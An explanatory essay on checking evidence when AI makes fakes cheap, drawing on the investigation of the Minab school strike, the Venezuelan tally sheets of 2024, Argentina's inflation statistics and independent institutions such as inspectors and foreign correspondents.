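These rules make it easier to detect whether someone tampered with the material or reported it selectively after it was collected, but they can't correct for a video that was already false when the investigator found it.

### What hit the school in Minab

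On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, an air strike destroyed much of the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). Iranian officials blamed the United States and Israel.

Accounts that support restoring Iran's monarchy soon blamed a failed IRGC rocket and posted a picture of the supposed launch. A journalist who covers Iran recounts in New Lines Magazine's *Investigation Debunks Claims IRGC Bombed Iranian School* (2026) that another user traced the picture to Zanjan, about 1,300 km from Minab. The picture showed snow-capped mountains, which Minab does not have. The next day, similar accounts circulated a screenshot of an IRGC "confession", but it came from a pro-monarchy Telegram channel.

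The journalist searched for copies of a video of the damaged school and found none from before 28 February. A source had said the school was on Resalat Boulevard. After about half an hour of comparing trees and building outlines with satellite images, the journalist had a likely location, which a match posted on Telegram helped to confirm. The article reports three independent geolocations, but at least one relied partly on a posted answer, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate discoveries would be. However, anyone can check the location by repeating the comparison with satellite images.

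Amnesty International's *USA/Iran* used more than 30 satellite images, 28 videos and 30 photographs to investigate the strike. A satellite image from 10:23 local time helped narrow down when it happened, because the school and the base were still undamaged. Iranian officials put the strike at 10:45. The school building stood inside the base's perimeter in 2013, but by 2016 new walls separated the two and the school had its own entrances.

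The first good evidence of the weapon came on 8 March, when Iran's semi-official Mehr news agency released footage of a missile hitting the base. Bellingcat and the Associated Press each located a three-second clip of it, according to The Times of Israel's *New clip further implicates US in deadly strike on Iran girls' school*. Bellingcat matched walls, power poles and cables with satellite images, checked the shadows and looked for signs of AI generation (Ramirez Uribe and Tuquero, 2026, *Trump blamed Iran for a strike that hit a girls' school*). NPR traced the camera to a housing development under construction across the street and recognised the sign of a clinic inside the base (Michigan Public, 2026).

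Bellingcat identified the missile as a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile. Britain, Japan, Australia and the Netherlands also own Tomahawks, but none of them was fighting in the war.

The Mehr video did not show the school being hit. Later in March, Iran's foreign ministry released two more videos, which Bellingcat's *Two Waves of Bombing* compares with the earlier footage:

| Video | What it shows | Time, from shadows |
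|---|---|---|
| Substation video, filmed from 2.5 km away | At least ten impacts in 50 seconds, one of them in the area of the school | 10:30 to 11:30 |
| Telegram video | The school smouldering after the strike | About the same time |
| Mehr video | A Tomahawk hitting the base | 13:30 to 14:30 |
| Clinic video, filmed from 2 km away | Three Tomahawks hitting the clinic and two other buildings, including the impact in the Mehr video | The same as the Mehr video |

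The investigators traced lines of sight past a water tower and concluded that the video was probably filmed at an electrical substation. The fourth explosion was in the area of the school, but another damaged building stood about 100 metres from the school, so they could not tell which of the two the missile had hit.

The shadows suggested two waves of strikes, with the school hit in the earlier one. The New York Times (2026) also found that the base was struck again within about two hours. The Mehr video therefore probably shows a later attack than the one that destroyed the school. The video is good evidence that the United States was firing Tomahawks at the base that day, but only indirect evidence about the school.

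Missile fragments shown on Iranian state television had a similar weakness. The New York Times matched a contract number on one fragment to a Tomahawk contract, and Bellingcat also recognised the parts. But Bellingcat could not verify where the fragments were found, and a real Tomahawk fragment could have come from the neighbouring base.

By 9 March Bellingcat, The New York Times, the Associated Press and CNN had concluded that the United States had probably carried out the strike. They relied partly on American statements. On 2 March General Dan Caine, the top US military officer, had confirmed that the navy fired Tomahawks in southern Iran on the day of the strike.

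### What American officials said later

On 7 March President Trump said the strike "was done by Iran". When Ramirez Uribe and Tuquero asked for evidence, the White House pointed to his later claim that other countries, including Iran, have Tomahawks. On 10 March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said open sources were not the place to determine what had happened.

The next day The New York Times reported that a preliminary US military investigation had found the United States responsible. *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) attributes the strike to a "targeting error", and *Iran* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) attributes it to outdated targeting data. According to *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026), the military took the coordinates from an intelligence database that still listed the school as part of the base. The military's finding is valuable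 corroboration because the military has its own targeting and launch records, which do not depend on the Iranian videos, but the public knows of the finding only through leaks.

The full report remained secret. Investigators submitted their findings in April, according to a CNN story carried by KEYT. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) quotes the Centcom chief as saying on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end". In late June Trump said "I don’t think it was us", according to *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by 95.5 WSB. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, report that members of Congress demanded on 13 July that the Pentagon release the findings.

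In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime in Minab. The State Department said it did not consider the mission's report credible. In October Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon's own report blamed flawed intelligence, old imagery and overreliance on AI, and that Hegseth's advisers wanted to withhold it until after the 3 November elections.

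Open-source investigators established the place, the approximate time and the probable attacker within ten days. They could not observe the targeting process. The number of missiles also remains uncertain: Crust News writes that two hit the school, while the Associated Press lists the number as still unknown.

### How many people died

Reports give very different death tolls, and nearly all of them originate with Iranian authorities or media. Amnesty International's *USA/Iran* (2026) gives 168 dead in the version dated 16 March and 156 in the version on Amnesty's British site.

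| Dead | Who gave the figure | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| At least 108 | Iranian Red Crescent, 28 February | New Lines Magazine |
| 168 | Iranian authorities | Amnesty International, 16 March version |
| 156 | Iranian authorities | Amnesty International, British version |
| At least 175 | Iranian media | Bellingcat |
| 182 (168 children and 14 adults) | Iranian state media | CNN, carried by KEYT |
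| 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers | The Minab prosecutor's final count | Crust News |

The number 168 appears once as the total and once as the number of children, so someone may have copied it and changed its meaning. In early March the Iranian judiciary's news agency announced that at least 110 schoolchildren had died, but its breakdown of 66 boys and 54 girls adds up to 120.

Amnesty could not corroborate any total, because Iran had shut down the internet and the organisation had no access to the site. Videos of rescuers and satellite images of a collapsed roof can't show how many people were underneath. A list of names would be easier to check than a number, since neighbours and relatives could confirm or dispute each entry. On 7 March the authorities published pictures of 119 dead children, but four months after the strike the Associated Press still knew of no complete list.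 In June Sky News announced a film with what it called the first reporting from Minab by Western journalists.

### The photograph of the graves

Days after the strike, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves. Some opposition accounts run by Iranians abroad immediately called it AI-generated. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) reports that later checks showed the photograph was authentic. The paper also notes that the Iranian state has long dismissed evidence of its own violence as foreign fabrication.

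There was some reason to suspect the picture, because it came from a government with an obvious interest in it. Amnesty found that the authorities forced some bereaved families into a state-run mass funeral and filmed traumatised survivors for propaganda. But a government can make propaganda from a real photograph of real graves. The accusers did not distinguish propaganda from fakery. They benefited from the liar's dividend, because they could dismiss real evidence as fake without having to fake anything themselves.

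### Why a fake must agree with everything else

The main argument for open-source investigation is that a single fake is easy to make, but it must match every other record of the same place and time. A false video of the Minab strike would need the right water tower, the right shadows and smoke blowing in the right direction. It would also have to be consistent with the other videos. Amnesty analysed 28, which form 378 pairs, and any pair that shows the same thing could expose a contradiction.

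Suppose a genuine video passes every check, while a fake passes each of k checks with probability p, independently of the others. Passing all of them then has a likelihood ratio of

1 / pᵏ

in favour of the video. With p = 0.3 and six checks, this is about 1,370. Even someone who started at 100 to 1 against the video should now think it is probably real.

The weak point is the assumption that p, the chance of a fake passing a check, is 0.3 for every check. If the forger used the same satellite map as the investigator, the fake will match the map, and p for that check is 1. If p is 1 for four of the six checks, the likelihood ratio falls from 1,370 to 1 / 0.3², or about 11. An investigator should therefore count only the checks that the forger could not have prepared for.

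AI makes such preparation easier. NPR noted in March that AI-generated videos of the war typically lacked details of a specific place, unless they showed a famous landmark, and often got the physics of explosions wrong. Both weaknesses are temporary. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, could already generate a scene that users could move through and that stayed consistent for a few minutes. A forger could also build a 3D model of Minab from satellite images, set the sun to its position at 10:45 and film the same invented explosion from 28 angles. All 378 pairs of videos would then agree because they came from the same 3D model.

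Russian sources increasingly use AI-generated and AI-altered videos to claim areas that Russia has not seized, according to Bern's analysis for the Institute for the Study of War, *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026). Altered videos are particularly hard to catch with geolocation, because if someone adds soldiers and a flag to real drone footage of a town, every street and roof will still match the map.

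Even a genuine flag video may show only that a few soldiers reached one street and filmed themselves before retreating, so investigators have to test the claim that Russia holds the town. If Russia does hold it, Ukrainian soldiers should stop appearing in new footage from the town's centre, and nearby fighting should move west.

Forgers can also tamper with the records that investigators use for comparison. Participants in a Princeton and New York University workshop described by Schellmann and Kshirsagar discussed fake organisations with working websites, plausible domain histories and invented records. Checking a fact may therefore require checking the records that support it. For example, anyone can edit OpenStreetMap, so a forger could add a building to the map before releasing a video of it. An investigator would have to check the map's public editing history to see when the building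 was added.

### When the argument still holds

Agreement among records remains strong evidence when some of them predate the event or are outside the forger's control. Satellite images from 2016 show the walls around the school in Minab, and nobody could have planted them there to support a story about 2026.

The first videos, published on 28 February, show the western side of the school in ruins and the eastern side still standing. Satellite images from 4 March show the same half missing. As with the timestamped video of the damaged warehouse, a forger working on the day of the strike would have had to guess what the later images would show.

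Details that satellites can't see also help investigators detect fakes. The housing development in NPR's example was under construction, so a fake would need to show the walls as they stood that day. Someone at the site could check this, but a forger with a helper in the town could also find out how the walls looked.

These checks are often better at confirming that an event happened than at authenticating any single file. A fake video of the Minab strike could agree with all the genuine records because the strike was real. Investigators might be certain the strike happened but unable to tell whether a particular clip was authentic.

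The argument is weakest for small events. An arrest in a back street may leave one phone video and nothing to compare it with. The argument also fails if a gatekeeper can hide the records that disagree, or if satellite companies withhold their images, since the remaining records may agree only because the others are missing.

### How matching footage can still mislead

On 17 October 2023 an explosion struck the Al-Ahli Arab Hospital in Gaza City. Newsrooms first cited Gaza's health ministry, which blamed Israel, and then published visual investigations, some of which contradicted one another. Corrections and editors' notes followed. Columbia Journalism Review writes that the episode damaged the credibility of visual investigations because readers had learned to expect indisputable results.

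Several teams relied on the same television footage of a projectile breaking up over Gaza shortly before the explosion, and took the projectile for a Palestinian rocket that fell on the hospital. The New York Times later concluded that the object had come from Israel, had burst about 3 km from the hospital and probably had nothing to do with the explosion. The footage was genuine and correctly timed, but the teams had assumed that the projectile was linked to the explosion. Their agreement made this assumption look better supported than it was, because they were all relying on the same footage.

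### How well AI detectors work

AI detectors can be unreliable, though many people would rather use one than compare a suspicious video with maps. Deepfake-Eval-2024 is a benchmark of real and fake files that circulated online in 2024. Openly available detectors scored 45% to 50% lower on it than on older test sets, using a standard measure of how well they separate real from fake. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts. Both generators and detectors have changed since then, and a detector can always fall behind the newest generator.

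Journalists at the workshop also said the scores are hard to use. A tool may give a 70% probability that an image is not AI-generated, but a reporter has to decide whether to publish the image and usually can't explain how the tool arrived at the figure. Schellmann and Kshirsagar add that developers build many of these tools without involving journalists.

A detector's result is best treated as one more piece of evidence. Suppose a tool flags 90% of fakes and 10% of genuine videos. A flag then multiplies the odds that a video is fake by 9 (the likelihood ratio). If an anonymous clip was equally likely to be fake or genuine before the test, a flag makes the odds 9 to 1 that it is fake. If other records have already put the odds at 500 to 1 that a video is genuine, the same flag lowers them to about 56 to 1.

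People who look for visual errors make similar mistakes. Alimardani and Rigot describe Saeed Ismail, a young man displaced from northern Gaza who was raising money online for food. Social media users accused him of being AI-generated because the embroidered words on his blanket were garbled, though real blankets often carry misspelled English. He spent hours trying to prove that he existed.

### AI as an assistant, and the cost of checking

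AI is more useful for finding evidence than for judging it. Many newsrooms used AI and similar tools to search the Epstein files, a huge collection of documents, according to Schellmann and Kshirsagar. In June 2025, Bellingcat asked 20 AI models where the same 25 photographs were taken. The best versions of ChatGPT beat the image search tool Google Lens, though all the models sometimes invented details.

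When an AI model suggests where an image was taken, an invented detail does limited harm because a location is easier to check than to find. If the model suggests a street in Minab, an investigator can look for the image's water tower on a satellite map, and so has to trust only the map. AI tools that sharpen blurred pictures are riskier because they fill in missing detail with guesses, and nothing in the sharpened picture shows which parts are real.

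AI has also made calling a witness, one of the oldest checks, less reliable. Schellmann and Kshirsagar ask how a reporter can know that the person on a Zoom call is who they claim to be. Emily Tripp of Airwars told Columbia Journalism Review that investigators "might have to be a little bit more imaginative".

Investigators will have to check events with few people. Bellingcat, one of the best-known groups in the field, has a few dozen staff and an annual budget of a few million euros, though volunteers help with tasks such as geolocation. A state could produce hundreds of detailed fakes in the time such a group needs to check one, keeping the group too busy to investigate the real event.

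## Institutions that count and report separately

Elections, price statistics, arms inspections and foreign reporting can give a society a second account from people who don't answer to the first source. A state can keep a few dozen investigators busy with fake videos, but it would have more trouble obstructing tens of thousands of people who each watched one polling station count its votes and took home a signed copy of the result. These accounts still depend largely on people's word, and philosophers disagree about how far we can trust it once recordings are easy to fake.

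### What keeps testimony honest

Rini (2020) argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* that recordings keep testimony honest in two ways. They correct lies afterwards, as in 1974, when a White House tape showed that President Nixon had lied about the Watergate cover-up. More importantly, they discourage lies in advance, because people who talk about a public event know that someone may have filmed it. Rini calls this support the epistemic backstop.

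Her main fear is that after a few public disputes over famous recordings, people will treat every recording as just another person's word, and liars will have less to fear from cameras. This worries her more than people believing deepfakes, which are recordings that AI has made or altered. People managed without recordings before the nineteenth century, but nobody alive today has practice doing so. Losing trust in recordings would also hurt people whose word others tend to discount, such as Black Americans who have filmed police violence.

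Photo-editing software did not cause such a collapse. In Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), Rini replies that "we're falling down one ledge at a time," because people could check doubtful photographs against video but may have nothing to check doubtful video against.

Don Fallis argues more modestly in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) that deepfakes reduce the information that videos carry. Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, explains the argument with snakes. A coral snake's colouring warns predators that it is venomous, but the warning is less informative where harmless king snakes look much the same. Suppose that a politician's real gaffe leads to a video half the time, and that a convincing fake appears one time in a thousand when there was no gaffe. The video's likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.001, or 500. If fakes become common enough to appear one time in twenty, the ratio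 falls to 10, so the video is still evidence but much weaker.

Habgood-Coote (2023) argues in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* that trusting recordings has always required trusting people. When people believe a news photograph, they rely on photographers and editors who punish faking. After the Paris Commune of 1871, the photographer Eugène Appert sold montages of its alleged atrocities, with communards' heads on actors' bodies. In 1898, film-makers used toy boats to show naval battles of the Spanish-American War. Newspaper photographs became more reliable when photographers built a profession around accuracy and turned "faker" into an insult.

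Habgood-Coote also thought that most deepfakes were crude and hard to make, which is no longer true. His historical argument still holds, but professional norms mainly restrain people with a job or reputation to lose, and people who post anonymously risk neither. Other philosophers think the alarm is exaggerated. Sorell's *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections* (2022) disputes both Rini's and Fallis's predictions, and Atencia-Linares's *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (2022) argues that the threat may be negligible even if deepfakes produce more false positives.

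These views imply different priorities. If Rini is right, a society needs some evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's word, which is a reason to invest in instruments and secure cameras. On Fallis's account, anything that makes false videos rarer or easier to recognise will help. Habgood-Coote's view implies protecting the people and rules behind the recordings. Wilde (2025), in *Pyrite or Panic?*, likewise prefers institutional safeguards to digital ones.

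Habgood-Coote suggests in a footnote that different sources of testimony can check one another, even without recordings to back them up. This is possible only if the sources are separate, and some institutions exist to provide separate sources.

### How a parallel vote count works

A national election result is the sum of many small counts. Each polling station writes its totals on a tally sheet, and a central authority adds up the sheets. A parallel vote count checks the addition:

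1. A civic group draws a random sample of polling stations and keeps the list secret, so that nobody can behave honestly only at those stations.
2. It sends a trained observer to each one to watch the count and copy down the result.
3. The observers send their figures straight to the group by phone or text message.
4. Statisticians estimate each candidate's national share and compare it with the official result.

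If stations are about the same size, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × s / √n,

where n is the number of stations in the sample and s is the standard deviation of a candidate's share between stations. With 900 stations and a spread of 15 points, the margin is 1.96 × 15 / 30, or about plus or minus 1 point. If the sample gives a candidate 45% and the authority announces 52%, chance is not a believable explanation.

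Gaps in the sample can do more harm than a small sample. If soldiers turn observers away from a fifth of the chosen polling stations, and a candidate does 10 points better there than elsewhere, the estimate of that candidate's vote share will be 2 points too low. A larger sample with the same gap won't fix the error.

A parallel count also relies on each station's result, so it can't detect vote buying. In Kenya in 2017, a parallel count matched the official result, but the Supreme Court annulled the election because of irregularities, including in how officials transmitted the results.

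Separate counts can help remove a ruler. When Chile voted in 1988 on whether General Pinochet should stay in power, the opposition collected its own results from polling stations. The government released early figures that favoured Pinochet, then delayed the rest. That night the head of the air force, a member of the ruling junta, told reporters that Pinochet had lost.

### How Venezuela's opposition collected the tally sheets

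In Venezuela's presidential election of 28 July 2024, President Nicolás Maduro faced Edmundo González, whom the main opposition alliance chose after the authorities kept its first two choices off the ballot. The fullest account is *Observation of the 2024 Presidential Election in Venezuela* (2025) by The Carter Center, an American organisation that sent 17 experts and observers at the electoral council's invitation.

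Each of the 30,026 voting machines gave voters a paper receipt to put in a ballot box. After the polls closed, it printed a tally sheet with the votes for each candidate, a QR code containing the same figures, and a hash. Polling staff and party agents signed the sheet. The machine then sent its totals to the council in Caracas and printed more copies of the sheet for the agents. The Carter Center's *Center Finds Democracy Thwarted in Venezuela* explains that party agents have a legal right to these copies. Some stations refused to hand them over or kept opposition agents out, but most did not.

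Shortly after midnight, with 80% of the sheets counted, the council declared Maduro the winner by 51.2% to 44.2%. It called the result irreversible, although his lead was about 704,000 votes and some 2.3 million were uncounted. It published no results by polling station, which it blamed on a cyberattack against its website. The Carter Center points out that the council could still have given the parties the data on a flash drive. The council then cancelled all three remaining audits, one of which would have compared the machines' memories with the paper receipts.

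The announced numbers were themselves odd. The council gave Maduro 5,150,092 votes, González 4,445,978 and the other candidates 462,704, for a total of 10,058,774. Multiplying that total by 51.2%, 44.2% and 4.6%, and rounding to whole votes, gives exactly these three figures. Real counts would come this close to round tenths of a percent about once in 100 million elections. The figures were almost certainly not a direct tally, and somebody apparently calculated the votes from the percentages. That alone doesn't prove fraud, since it might have been a clumsy way to prepare an announcement.

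Meanwhile, opposition agents and volunteers had photographed their copies of the tally sheets. Within five days, the campaign posted sheets from 24,532 stations, or 81.7% of the total, on a public website. These sheets showed 67.1% of the vote for González and 30.4% for Maduro. Tally sheets have long been the ultimate proof of election results in Venezuela, according to Newsday's *AP review of Venezuela opposition-provided vote tallies casts doubt on government's election results* (2024).

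### How outsiders tested the sheets

The government called the sheets forgeries. Outsiders first checked whether the website's figures matched its images of the sheets. For its *Review of tally sheets and electoral documents* (2024), the Colombian election-monitoring group MOE Colombia downloaded the 21,952 sheets that software could read. It compared at least 100 images with the data and found no errors. The Carter Center checked a random sample of 100 stations and also found none. If 3% of the entries had been wrong, a sample of that size would have included at least one error about 95% of the time.

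Matching figures could still come from forged sheets, so the investigators also examined the sheets. MOE Colombia found that the QR codes matched the figures. After social media claims of repeated signatures, it inspected at least 100 sheets and found one with signatures that looked alike. The Carter Center examined original sheets and found the council's security paper, signatures, hashes and digital signatures. The photographs varied in quality, as expected from thousands of different phones.

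Two other checks were independent of the opposition's website. A Venezuelan fact-checking group gathered photos and videos of results that people had posted from polling stations, and found them consistent with the sheets. Maduro's party also had agents at the stations who were entitled to the same copies. A single authentic sheet with different totals would have exposed a forgery, but neither the party nor the council produced such a sheet.

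The missing sheets could not have changed the winner. González led by 3,915,001 votes, while the stations without published sheets had only 3,576,544 registered voters. The Carter Center calculates that if all of them had voted for Maduro, González would still have won 50.2% to 47.8%.

This proof only just worked. González's lead was equal to about 22% of the registered voters at the stations with published sheets. If those stations hold a share c of all registered voters, his lead exceeds every possible missing vote only if

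0.22c > 1 − c,

which means that c must be above about 82%. The published sheets covered 83.2%. If agents had lost a few hundred more sheets, the remaining evidence would have been overwhelming but no longer a matter of simple arithmetic.

MOE Colombia reached the same conclusion from fewer sheets by using the council's figure for the total number of votes. González led by 3,500,797 votes, more than the 2,871,377 that MOE calculated were outstanding. MOE's totals imply slightly fewer outstanding votes, which strengthens the conclusion. Unlike the Carter Center's method, this one assumes that the council reported the total honestly.

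An Associated Press analysis, *Vote tallies provided by Venezuela opposition casts doubt on official election results* (Garcia Cano, Goodman and Kastanis, 2024), also found that González had won far more votes. These analyses used the same scans, so their agreement is better evidence that the arithmetic is right than that the sheets are authentic.

### What the sheets changed

Because anyone could add up the tally sheets in 2024, Venezuela avoided a repeat of the argument over its 2004 referendum on removing President Hugo Chávez, when experts had to judge from patterns in the votes whether there had been fraud. Carriquiry (2012), in *Election Forensics and the 2004 Venezuelan Presidential Recall Referendum as a Case Study*, recounts that international observers endorsed the official result of 59% to 41% for keeping him. Hausmann and Rigobon (2011), in *In Search of the Black Swan*, found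 statistical patterns compatible with fraud and argued that the sample for the official audit was neither random nor representative. Other statisticians found no evidence of fraud, and *Forensic Analysis of the Venezuelan Recall Referendum* (2012) describes years of contradictory papers.

The sheets also affected Maduro's standing abroad. More than 20 countries and international organisations demanded the full results, and several governments recognised González as the winner. A Carter Center expert told the Organization of American States that the ruling party itself knew the truth, according to CBS News.

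But the sheets did not change who governed. By 20 August, Foro Penal, a Venezuelan legal aid group, had counted more than 1,500 illegal arrests by the authorities. On 22 August the supreme court upheld the official result after a review with no published method and no opposition agents present. González fled to Spain. Maduro, who kept control of the armed forces and the courts, did not face a commander who accepted the count, as had happened in Chile. He began a new term in January 2025 and held power until American forces captured him a year later, when his vice-president took over.

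### Argentina's inflation and the supermarket websites

Governments can also publish false economic statistics, and few citizens can check them from memory. In 2007 Argentina's government replaced the official in charge of the consumer price index, and the published inflation rate soon looked implausibly low. The government had a financial motive to understate inflation, because payments on some of its bonds rose with the official rate.

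The economist Alberto Cavallo tested the index in a 2013 article. From October 2007 to March 2011, his software recorded prices every day from the website of a large supermarket in each of five Latin American countries. An index of this kind works as follows:

1. The software divides each product's price today by its price yesterday.
2. It takes the geometric mean of these ratios within each category, such as dairy products, so that one price doubling and another halving cancel out.
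3. It weights the categories by their share of household spending and multiplies the daily changes together.

In Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, the online index roughly matched official inflation. In Argentina it rose by about 20% a year, compared with an official rate of about 8%. Over four years, prices would rise by 107% at the first rate and 36% at the second. The match in the other four countries suggests that the method wasn't at fault. Supermarket websites leave out rents and most services, but those omissions could hardly explain so large a gap.

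In 2011 the Argentine government fined consultancies that published their own inflation estimates. Opposition members of Congress, who were protected by parliamentary immunity, then began announcing an average of private estimates each month. Cavallo worked in the United States, beyond the government's reach. In 2013 the International Monetary Fund censured Argentina over its data, and a new government replaced the index in 2016.

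### Economic growth and night-time light

Shop prices say little about a whole economy, but satellites can see some of its electric light. In a 2022 article, the economist Luis Martínez compared official economic growth with night-time light in 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. He measured how autocratic each country was with the ratings of Freedom House, an American research group. In simplified form, his model is

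growth in reported GDP = (a + b × autocracy) × growth in light.

If governments reported honestly and light tracked economic activity equally well everywhere, b would be zero. Martínez found that b was positive, so the same increase in light went with more reported growth in autocracies. His results suggest that autocracies exaggerate annual growth by as much as 35%. At that rate, a government would report true growth of 4% as 5.4%. After ten years, an economy that had grown by 48% would appear to have grown by 69%.

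Martínez tested many other possible explanations, such as autocracies having industries that use less light, and none accounted for the gap. The gap was also larger where governments had more reason to exaggerate. Poor countries can lose access to cheap World Bank loans if their reported income rises too far, and the gap appeared only in countries that no longer qualified. This pattern fits manipulation better than a difference in lighting. But the result is an average over many countries, so it can't show that any particular one manipulated its figures.

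### Pressure on statistical agencies in 2025 and 2026

On 1 August 2025 President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, hours after the bureau reported weak job growth and cut its estimates for the previous two months by 258,000 jobs. He said the figures were "rigged" but gave no evidence. Such revisions are normal, because some employers answer the survey late. There is no sign that the bureau falsified its figures before or after the dismissal, but its staff now know that they may lose their jobs for publishing an unwelcome number.

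The bureau also stopped collecting prices in three cities in 2025 because it was short of staff. It collected so little data during that autumn's government shutdown that it never published a consumer price index for October. In Argentina, the head of the statistics agency resigned in February 2026 after the government postponed a new price index with updated spending weights.

Private figures can partly fill such gaps. ADP, a company that processes payrolls, publishes its own estimate of American employment. But ADP regularly adjusts its series to match the bureau's fuller count of jobs, and online price indexes usually take their spending weights from official surveys. If the official data became unreliable, the private figures would gradually get worse too.

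### Rival states as witnesses

A government's enemies have good reason to expose its lies. When the United States announced in 1969 that it had landed men on the Moon, the Soviet Union could follow space missions by radio and would have gained enormously from revealing a hoax. Its newspapers reported the landing instead. Let d be the probability that a rival would both detect a fake and expose it. If the event was real, there is no fake to expose, so the likelihood ratio of the rival's silence is

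1 / (1 − d).

With d = 0.9 the ratio is 10, but with d = 0.1 it is only 1.1. Silence is therefore good evidence only if the rival was able to see the truth and wanted to publish it.

Rival governments can expose each other's false claims, but they don't always report what they know. In May 1960 the United States said that a lost U-2 spy plane had been studying the weather. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then revealed that he had the living pilot and parts of the plane, and the United States had to admit that it was spying. But the Soviet government had known of the flights since 1956 and had said little in public, partly because complaining would have shown that it couldn't stop them. Anyone who took its near-silence as proof that there were no flights would have been wrong.

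A rival government's confirmation of a fact is strongest when the fact damages that government. In January 2020, for example, Iran denied for three days that it had shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, then admitted it. An accusation against an enemy is much weaker evidence, because a government might make it whether or not it was true.

### How inspectors get through the door

Inspectors can look inside buildings that satellites can only photograph from above, but like nuclear test monitors, they need the host country's consent. States usually agree because they want the same access in return, or something else, such as nuclear fuel or an end to sanctions. Under the New START treaty, the United States and Russia could each make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year of the other's nuclear forces.

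Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) put seals and cameras on nuclear material. They also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths to collect dust, which laboratories in several countries analyse. In 2003 Iran renovated a workshop before it let inspectors take samples there, but the samples still contained particles of enriched uranium.

A government can end inspectors' access whenever it decides the agreement is no longer worth keeping. New START inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and the treaty expired in February 2026. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran kept inspectors out of those sites, so the IAEA could no longer verify what had happened to about 440 kg of highly enriched uranium.

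Governments can also misuse inspectors or ignore them. In the 1990s American intelligence used a UN inspection team in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping, which gave Iraq a real reason to call the inspectors spies. A new team carried out more than 700 inspections in the months before the invasion of March 2003 and found no active programme to make banned weapons. The United States invaded anyway, and its own investigators later found no stockpiles.

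### The decline of resident correspondents

Foreign correspondents don't need an invitation to visit a site, though they usually need a visa to enter the country. A reporter who lives there can go to the hospital after a depot explodes, count the bodies and interview people who have no reason to trust the government. The three main international news agencies also have different owners and sources of income. American news organisations own the Associated Press as a cooperative, a Canadian company owns Reuters, and Agence France-Presse gets part of its income from the French state.

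The American Journalism Review counted 307 foreign correspondents at American newspapers in 2003 and 234 in 2011. In February 2026 The Washington Post dismissed about a third of its staff and closed or shrank many of its foreign bureaus. In March 2025 the American government placed on leave nearly all of the roughly 1,300 staff of Voice of America, a state-funded broadcaster in 49 languages.

Some governments also keep reporters out. China expelled at least 18 correspondents of American newspapers in 2020. For at least two years after October 2023, Israel barred foreign journalists from entering Gaza independently, so the world relied on local reporters, many of whom died in the war. The Committee to Protect Journalists counted a record 129 journalists and media workers killed worldwide in 2025.

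Where few reporters remain, all three agencies may buy pictures from the same local freelancer, and their reports then share one evidence root.

### Why some second counts are better than others

Venezuela's opposition succeeded because so many people held its evidence. On election night, only three officials could see the council's national totals, so an adversary could announce a false result by controlling just those three. To hide the true result, the adversary would have had to take sheets or phones from agents at thousands of stations before they could send a photograph.

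Public receipts matter as much as the number of people counting. If the agents had only phoned in their totals, the government could have accused them of lying, and outsiders would have had nothing to examine. Separate funding protects the counters from a single budget cut, though foreign money can let a government dismiss them as working for another state.

Even an honest second count usually borrows something from the first:

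| Second count | Who usually pays | What outsiders can check | What it shares with the official account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party tally sheets | Parties and volunteers | Scans, QR codes and signatures | Voter register and machines |
| Parallel vote count | Civic groups, often with foreign grants | Sampling method and totals | The count at each station |
| Online price index | A university or company | Saved shop prices | Spending weights |
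| Night-time light | The satellite's owner | Public satellite data | Official GDP, for calibration |
| Arms inspection | Member states | Published reports, but rarely the raw data | The host's own declarations |
| Resident correspondent | A news organisation | Names, pictures and documents | Often the same officials as sources |

Venezuela's voter register is an example of such a shared fault. Civic groups estimated that it left out up to 3 million eligible people in the country, and it included only 69,211 of the millions who had emigrated. Neither the official result nor the opposition's tally sheets counted people missing from the register, so the sheets could show who won among those able to vote, but not whom the whole country would have chosen.

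Intimidation can also weaken the checks on later elections. The agents of 2024 took their photographs before they knew that mass arrests would follow. Fewer people may volunteer at the next election, which could leave too few sheets to prove the result. In 2024, that proof required at least about 82% coverage.

### Whether a society should have an official authority on truth

There is a case for letting one official body settle the matter when separate counts disagree. Tech Policy Press' *In Post-Authenticity AI Age, Knowledge Institutions Matter More Than Ever* argues that even signed media are only as credible as the institutions that validate them. Somebody must also run elections and calculate inflation, and courts decide disputed facts every day. Without an official record, whoever has the biggest audience could announce the result.

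A body that decides which account is true could become the most valuable institution to control. Venezuela's supreme court had this role in the 2024 presidential election. When two candidates asked it to annul its ruling, it refused because it had already decided the matter. Singapore's law goes further. Since 2019, ministers have been able to order publishers to correct or remove statements they judge false, and a publisher can go to court only after asking the minister to reconsider. When the American government announced a Disinformation Governance Board in April 2022, critics feared it would have a similar power. The government said the board would have no authority to censor anyone, but paused it within three weeks and later abolished it.

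An authority can also be honest and wrong. Habgood-Coote points out that until the 1980s, manufacturers and printers calibrated colour film for white skin, using reference cards that showed pale women, so even honest newspapers printed photographs that misrepresented people with darker skin. A body that certified pictures against the industry standard would have approved those photographs.

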